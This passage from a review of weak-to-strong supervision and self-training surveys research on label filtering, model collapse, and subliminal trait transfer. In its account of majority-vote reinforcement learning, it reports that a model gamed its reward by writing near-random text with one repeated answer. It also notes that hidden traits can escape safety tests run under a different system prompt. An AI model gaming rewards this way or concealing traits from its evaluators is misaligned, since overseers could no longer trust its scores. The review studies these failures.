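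The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. When training and testing used Qwen's default prompt, students with a wolf-loving teacher mentioned wolves in up to 50% of their answers, compared with 9% before training. When the researchers removed the prompt for the test, the figure fell to about 13%. A safety test with a different prompt could therefore miss the trait.

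Researchers still disagree about how traits pass from teacher to student. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that the student learns a direction in its hidden states that has the same effect as the teacher's instruction. Nief and colleagues cite earlier work that eliminated the transfer by excluding the tokens on which teacher and student made different predictions. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a teacher's trait can also strengthen related traits in the student, sometimes more than it strengthens the same trait, so testing only for the teacher's trait may not be enough.

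These experiments don't show that a small teacher can pass hidden traits to a larger student with a different base model. They are more relevant to methods in which a model learns from its own outputs. In-context refinement has almost the same structure, except that the prompt contains weak examples instead of the instruction. If those examples suggest an unwanted trait, the student might acquire it even from refined labels that show no sign of it. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) notes that most studies give the teacher its trait through a prompt or a direct change to its hidden states. These studies therefore provide less evidence about traits that a teacher acquires in training.

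### Whether small models can stand in for people

Most experiments on weak supervision use a small model in place of a person. This is a valid test only if students respond similarly to model errors and human errors. Burns and colleagues doubted that they do, because human errors may be easier for pretrained models to imitate.

Burns and colleagues found that larger students copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes, and they suggest that pretrained models may have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller ones. The trend could reverse when humans supervise more capable models, because a larger model has probably learned more about how people make mistakes. In the terms of Xue and colleagues, such a student can represent the cause of its teacher's mistakes and can therefore copy them.

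Models may also come to share human mistakes. Goel and colleagues cite a study in which image classifiers trained on more data made errors more like those of people. If language models follow the same pattern, people will be less able to notice a strong model's errors, and the model will be less likely to correct human errors.

The studies with human labels described earlier don't settle the question, because the time limit that Ye and colleagues used produces more slips than firm misconceptions, and the labels had little influence on Tao and Li's results.

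Burns and colleagues' other doubt concerned tasks that students had already seen in pretraining, and they addressed it in a small experiment with images. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, labelled pictures for a stronger student model whose pretraining had included no labels. The student still did much better than AlexNet. Weak-to-strong generalization therefore doesn't require the student to have seen the answers before, but the teacher in this experiment was again a model rather than a person.

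A more direct test would give the same student two equally accurate sets of labels for the same questions, one from people and one from a small model. Researchers could then compare how many of each teacher's mistakes the student repeats. Burns and colleagues propose a similar test in which third graders supervise the strongest available models.

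## What repeated rounds do to the labels

A student trained on refined labels can label new data for the next student. If each student makes fewer mistakes than its teacher, the labels improve with each round. But a student may also learn the mistakes the filter missed and pass them on to every later student.

By the purity formula, a filter that keeps a share t of correct labels and a share f of wrong ones multiplies the odds that a label is correct by t/f. With t = 0.9 and f = 0.2, the odds rise 4.5-fold. If half of the first labels are correct and each student is exactly as accurate as the labels it learned from, purity would reach 0.82 after one round, 0.95 after two and 0.99 after three.

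This calculation assumes that f stays at 0.2. The wrong labels left after the first round are ones the filter accepted, so a student trained on them learns to make mistakes the filter accepts. If f rises to 0.6, the same filter raises the purity of a half-correct set to only 0.60, instead of 0.82. In the worst case, the student corrects every mistake the filter caught and repeats every mistake it missed. It is then right 82% of the time, but all its wrong answers pass the filter, so a second round removes only correct labels and lowers purity to 0.80.

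### A chain of chess models

In their bootstrapping experiments, Burns and colleagues passed unfiltered labels up a series of increasingly large models. Uzunoğlu and colleagues added a neural trust function at each step. Qwen3-0.6B labelled chess puzzles for a larger model, which then taught a still larger one, and so on up to Qwen3-14B. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
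|---|---|---|---|
| One step from the 0.6B teacher, no filter | 27.0 | 33.7 | 38.1 |
| Chain, no filter | 30.1 | 34.2 | 39.1 |
| One step from the 0.6B teacher, with filter | 35.4 | 38.0 | 44.1 |
| One step from an 8B teacher, with filter | – | – | 46.1 |
| Chain with filter | 36.9 | 40.1 | 48.2 |
| Gold labels | 36.2 | 37.0 | 40.0 |

For the 14B student, chaining added 4.1 points with the filter and only 1.0 without it. About half of the 4.1 points came from having a larger final teacher, since a single filtered step from an 8B model reached 46.1%. The chain's advantage over a single step grew from 1.5 points to 2.1 and then 4.1 with the filter, but without it the advantage fell from 3.1 points to 0.5 and then rose to 1.0.

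The lead over gold labels is partly due to the choice of puzzles, but the chain still beat gold labels by 4.6 points on the puzzles the first trust function selected.

The chain depended on gold labels from outside. The first teacher had practised on 10,000 gold-labelled puzzles, because pretrained models often failed to write a valid move. Each new teacher also needed its own trust function, trained on puzzles with known solutions, because a trust function works on the hidden states of one particular teacher. These new gold labels may be why the filters kept working. The researchers chose chess for this experiment because its puzzle collection was large enough to supply all these labels, and few other tasks have such a large collection.

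### Confirmation bias

Researchers encountered the harmful version of the loop before language models became common. In semi-supervised learning, a model learns from a few gold labels and from its own predictions on unlabelled data, known as pseudo-labels. *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (Arazo, Ortego and colleagues, 2019) describes how a network that trains on its own wrong predictions becomes more confident in them and then harder to correct. Researchers call this confirmation bias.

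They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. After a short warm-up on the gold-labelled pictures, they used the network's predicted probabilities as labels for all the others and updated these labels after every pass through the data. The table shows the error rate in percent.

| Method | 500 gold labels | 4,000 gold labels |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-labels alone | 52.4 | 11.4 |
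| With at least 16 gold-labelled pictures per batch | 35.1 | 10.9 |
| With mixup | 32.1 | 7.2 |
| With both | 13.7 | 6.9 |

Mixup trains the network on blends of two pictures, with their labels blended in the same proportion, which makes it less overconfident. The other remedy uses the same gold labels more often by setting a minimum number of gold-labelled pictures per batch. With 500 gold labels among tens of thousands of pictures, an ordinary batch of 100 contains only about one gold-labelled picture, so almost all its labels are pseudo-labels. Setting the minimum too high also does harm, and raising it from 16 to 64 increased the error from 13.7% to 19.4%.

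A network trained only on the 500 gold labels had an error of about 44%, though on different test pictures, so the unprotected loop was probably worse than ignoring the unlabelled data. With 4,000 gold labels, the first predictions were good enough for the loop to help even without protection.

### Judges that favour their own kind

Goel and colleagues found that judges favour models similar to themselves, and this bias can also entrench mistakes. In a loop, students learn from answers the judge approved, so they may resemble it more with each round. The judge would then accept more of their wrong answers, which is one way f could rise from 0.2 to 0.6. A judge from the student's own model family would have this bias from the start. However, Goel and colleagues compared finished models, so their results don't show how quickly the bias would grow.

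Using a different or stronger model as the judge is not a reliable remedy. In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) had Llama-2-7B write summaries of news articles, then trained new copies of it on a selection of them. The selecting model kept the summaries whose words it predicted with the highest probability. When a fine-tuned Llama-3 made the selection, the new copies did about as well as copies trained on a random selection, even though the fine-tuned Llama-3 wrote better summaries than Llama-2. When Llama-2 selected from its own summaries, the new copies outperformed the model that had written them.

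The researchers suggest that Llama-2 picked examples that were easy to learn from, and that Llama-3's judgements were less related to the strengths and weaknesses of Llama-2's writing. There was only one round of selection, based on probability rather than explicit judgement, so the result doesn't show that self-preference is harmless over several rounds. The result is consistent with Fang and colleagues' finding that a more accurate image filter does not necessarily select better data.

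### Model collapse and the original data

In 2023, Shumailov and colleagues drew attention to model collapse, in which models get worse as each generation trains on text written by the previous one. Sampling alone can cause some of the damage. If one text in a thousand is of a certain kind, a sample of 1,000 texts has a 37% chance of containing none. A model trained on that sample may never produce such a text, and if it doesn't, later generations can't learn that kind from its output.

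Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, replied that this outcome depends on discarding the earlier data. They trained small language models of 9 to 125 million parameters on a collection of simple children's stories. Each model wrote a new collection of the same size, and they then trained a fresh model either on the new stories alone or on the original stories plus all those written since.

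When new stories replaced old ones, the models predicted real test stories less and less well. By the tenth round, the smallest model was writing sentences such as "She said goodbye her mom and said goodbye." When new stories were added to the old ones instead, the models' predictions stayed as good or improved slightly. The accumulated sets were also larger, so the researchers ran a control in which the replacement sets grew to the same size. The models still got worse, but more slowly.

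A simplified case with linear models explains the difference. Each round adds some random error to the labels. If the new data replace the old, the next model inherits all of that error. If the data accumulate, the new data make up only 1/n of the training set in round n, which reduces their contribution to the squared error to 1/n². The total error, relative to that of the first model, is then

- with replacement: 1 + 1 + 1 + … = n
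- with larger replacement sets: 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …
- with accumulation: 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …

After 100 rounds, these sums are 100, 5.2 and 1.6. The second keeps growing without limit, while the third never exceeds 1.65.

Accumulation worked less well in a test on photographs of faces. Models trained on accumulated data still got slowly worse, and details such as glasses disappeared from the generated pictures.

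The argument for accumulating data applies only partly to label refinement. It depends on the original data being the standard to preserve, but in label refinement the original labels come from a weak teacher. Keeping them limits further damage but also preserves the teacher's systematic errors. Accumulation also prevents decline only, whereas refinement is meant to produce improvement, which requires information about which labels are better. This is consistent with the control by Ye and colleagues, in which replacing labels without a judge made students worse.

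### Training on the most common answer

A model can also supply its own labels during reinforcement learning. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues had Qwen2.5-Math-7B answer each math problem 32 times. The most common answer became the label, so the labels changed as the model changed. Every attempt that matched the label earned a reward.

At first, accuracy on three sets of competition problems roughly doubled, and with two of the three training sets the best result matched training on gold labels. With DAPO, a harder collection of 17,398 problems, the model took 400 to 600 steps to reach about 75% of the final accuracy from gold labels, and then its accuracy collapsed. Accuracy also collapsed with the easier MATH problems when training lasted more than two passes through the data.

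The reward rose sharply just as accuracy fell. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to every problem. Because its answers always matched, it earned the highest possible reward. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* notes more generally that consensus does not independently guarantee correctness.

The problem can also affect one question at a time. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that this kind of training drives the probability of the model's most likely answer toward 1, whether or not that answer is right. Suppose a model gives the right answer in 40% of its attempts and one particular wrong answer in 45%. Training will tend to make it give that wrong answer every time.

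Accounts of the final state differ. In *Co-rewarding* (2025), models trained on majority answers also learned to put a consistent wrong answer in the final-answer box, but their reasoning stayed mostly coherent and their scores on programming and general knowledge hardly changed. The collapse there mainly affected the part of the output that determined the reward.

#### Damage that average scores hide

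In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) followed individual problems through this kind of training. Across three models and two mathematics benchmarks, accuracy declined on 21.6% of the problems, while the models newly learned to solve only 0.7%. Average scores still rose, because the models became more consistent on problems they could already solve.

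The weakest starting model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, got worse on 53.8% of the problems in a 500-problem test from MATH, the largest share of any model, even though its overall score rose from 43.9% to 52.1%. Qwen3-4B got worse on only 0.8%, because it already answered most problems correctly and the majority vote reinforced the right answers.

These categories understate how useful the method is to a user. A model that solves a problem more reliably is more useful, even if Lin and colleagues don't count the problem as learned. But the losses matter when training is repeated, because they seldom reversed. On the problems Llama ended up getting wrong, the right answer received about 58% of the votes early in training and almost none by the final third. Once nearly all attempts give the same wrong answer, none of the rewards favour the right one.

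The most common answer to a problem often changes between steps early in training. When it stops changing, the model has settled on an answer, which may be wrong. Detecting this warning sign requires no gold labels. Lin and colleagues reduce the reward while the answer is changing, give a small reward to frequent minority answers, and skip many updates on problems where a once-disputed answer has become dominant. These changes raised average accuracy on four benchmarks by 2 to 5 points over ordinary majority training. The largest relative gain, 54%, was on a set of 30 problems and amounts to fewer than three more correct answers.

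#### Stopping the collapse

One of three remedies that Shafayat and colleagues tested was to stop training when accuracy peaked on a small gold-labelled set. When that set was 1% of DAPO, about 170 problems, stopping at the peak also gave close to the best results on the other tests.

Another approach was to have the original model label all the problems once, by majority vote, and keep those labels fixed. Training was then much more stable and reached a similar accuracy, so in this experiment, updating the labels every round added risk but little benefit.

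The last remedy was to train only on the easiest third of the problems, which the model could identify by how often its own attempts agreed. The model kept improving through three passes and came close to the accuracy from training with gold labels on the full dataset. The majority answer is usually right on easy problems, so the first labels are better and the model gains less by repeating one answer instead of solving the problems.

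### When a loop stays stable

Feng and colleagues derived a threshold for how many wrong labels a filter can handle. In their simplified setting, a linear classifier learns from unlimited data in two equally common classes. With t and f defined as before, it learns the right rule if the share of wrong labels before filtering is below

t / (t + f)

Above this threshold, the classifier learns the opposite rule. For t = 0.9 and f = 0.2, the threshold is 0.82, so the classifier can learn correctly even if 80% of the original labels are wrong. If f rises to 0.6, the threshold drops to 0.60. The condition is equivalent to a purity above one half, meaning that most of the labels the filter keeps are correct.

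Real models gave a less abrupt result. The researchers trained a small transformer to calculate eigenvalues, numbers that characterise a matrix, and then trained new models on its answers. The first model was right about 20% of the time. Without a filter, new models did worse than the first even with 50 times as much data. With a perfect filter, accuracy nearly doubled. The new models began to surpass the first at a threshold of about 0.65, which corresponds to a filter that keeps every correct answer and just over half of the wrong ones. The theorem would require a stricter filter for an error rate of 80%. A looser one was probably enough because wrong eigenvalues are scattered over many possibilities, whereas with two classes every wrong label supports the same wrong rule.

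The first model often produced a correct answer but did not rank it first. At least one of its 50 most probable answers to a problem was correct 60.4% of the time, but its top-ranked answer was correct only 19.2% of the time. A filter can therefore improve the labels a great deal if it uses information other than the model's own confidence.

#### A little outside help in every round

Feng and colleagues studied one round of filtering. Amin, Babakniya and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Collapse*, worked out when a repeated process reaches nearly perfect accuracy. Each round has four steps:

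1. The current model attempts every problem k times.
2. A checker keeps the correct answers.
3. The problems with no correct answer go to a weak labeller outside the loop, which has to get at least a share β of them right. Nobody checks its answers.
4. The next model trains on both kinds of answer, together with the data from earlier rounds.

The weak labeller can be wrong most of the time because the model tries out the labeller's suggestions. Once a correct answer is in the training data, the next model has some chance of producing it, the checker recognises it, and it stays in the data. With β = 0.1, at least a tenth of the unsolved problems get a correct answer in each round.

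To reach an error of at most ε, the number of rounds T has to satisfy

T ≥ ln(2/ε)/β + 2α/(βε) + 1

Here α is the total weight of the weak labels in each round, compared with a weight of 1 for each of the model's own correct answers. For an error of 5% and α = 0.05, the formula gives 58 rounds if the labeller is right 10% of the time and 20 rounds if it is right 30% of the time. With 7,000 problems, the 10% case also requires about 170 attempts per problem in each round.

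The theorem assumes that the checker never makes a mistake, that the model fits its training data perfectly, and that the labeller stays above β on the remaining problems, which tend to be the hardest. If the labeller gets none of those problems right, the guarantee fails. Amin and colleagues argue that a person could keep up by correcting the improving model's nearly correct answers instead of writing answers from scratch.

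"Label Refinement by Weaker Models" tests the idea by training Gemma 2 2B for five rounds on GSM8K and on MBPP, a set of short programming problems. The weak labeller was the original model, given extra attempts. The table shows accuracy on new problems, in percent.

| Training data | GSM8K | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| None (pretrained model) | 21.9 | 27.4 |
| All of the model's own answers | 15.3 | 19.4 |
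| Its correct answers only | 37.1 | 32.0 |
| The same, plus weak labels for random problems | 42.0 | 33.4 |
| The same, plus weak labels for unsolved problems | 44.6 | 32.8 |
| Human-written solutions (one round) | 36.9 | 25.8 |

Filtering accounts for most of the improvement, and it made a harmful loop useful on both tasks. Weak labels helped further on GSM8K but made little difference on MBPP, which had only 374 training problems. The weak labels were better than the labeller's unselected output because the experiment used gold answers to choose them. If any of the labeller's attempts at a problem were correct, it kept only those. GSM8K accuracy was still 43.8% with a set in which half the weak labels were wrong.

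#### Fresh critiques over successive epochs

*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, June 2026) describes a loop in which the weak model writes critiques instead of labels. In each epoch, or pass through the training problems, the strong model answers the questions, the weak model criticises the answers, and the strong model revises them. The loop keeps a critique only if it is relevant and the revised answer is correct. The strong model then learns through on-policy self-distillation, in which only the copy of the model acting as teacher sees the critique. The next epoch starts with new answers, so the critiques address the strong model's current mistakes.

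One experiment used science questions from GPQA, with Qwen3-1.7B-Base as the critic and Qwen3-4B-Base as the strong model. Accuracy on 121 held-out questions rose from 38.2% before training to 42.7% in the sixth epoch, then fell to 39.3% in the tenth. The peak gain amounts to about five questions, and identifying the best epoch required gold labels for the held-out questions. Because there were only 129 training questions, the later decline may reflect overfitting as much as a fault in the critiques.

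The results were better for instruction following. With Phi-4-mini as the critic, Phi-4-14B improved from 61.6% to 68.1% on the IFEval benchmark during the first epoch. Its score dropped to 64.8% at the start of the second epoch and recovered to 68.7% by the end, 0.6 points above its best score in the first.

The filter in this method checks whether the revised answer is correct, so it also relies on an outside standard. Training on correct revised answers without critiques would show how much of the gain comes from the weak model and how much from the check.
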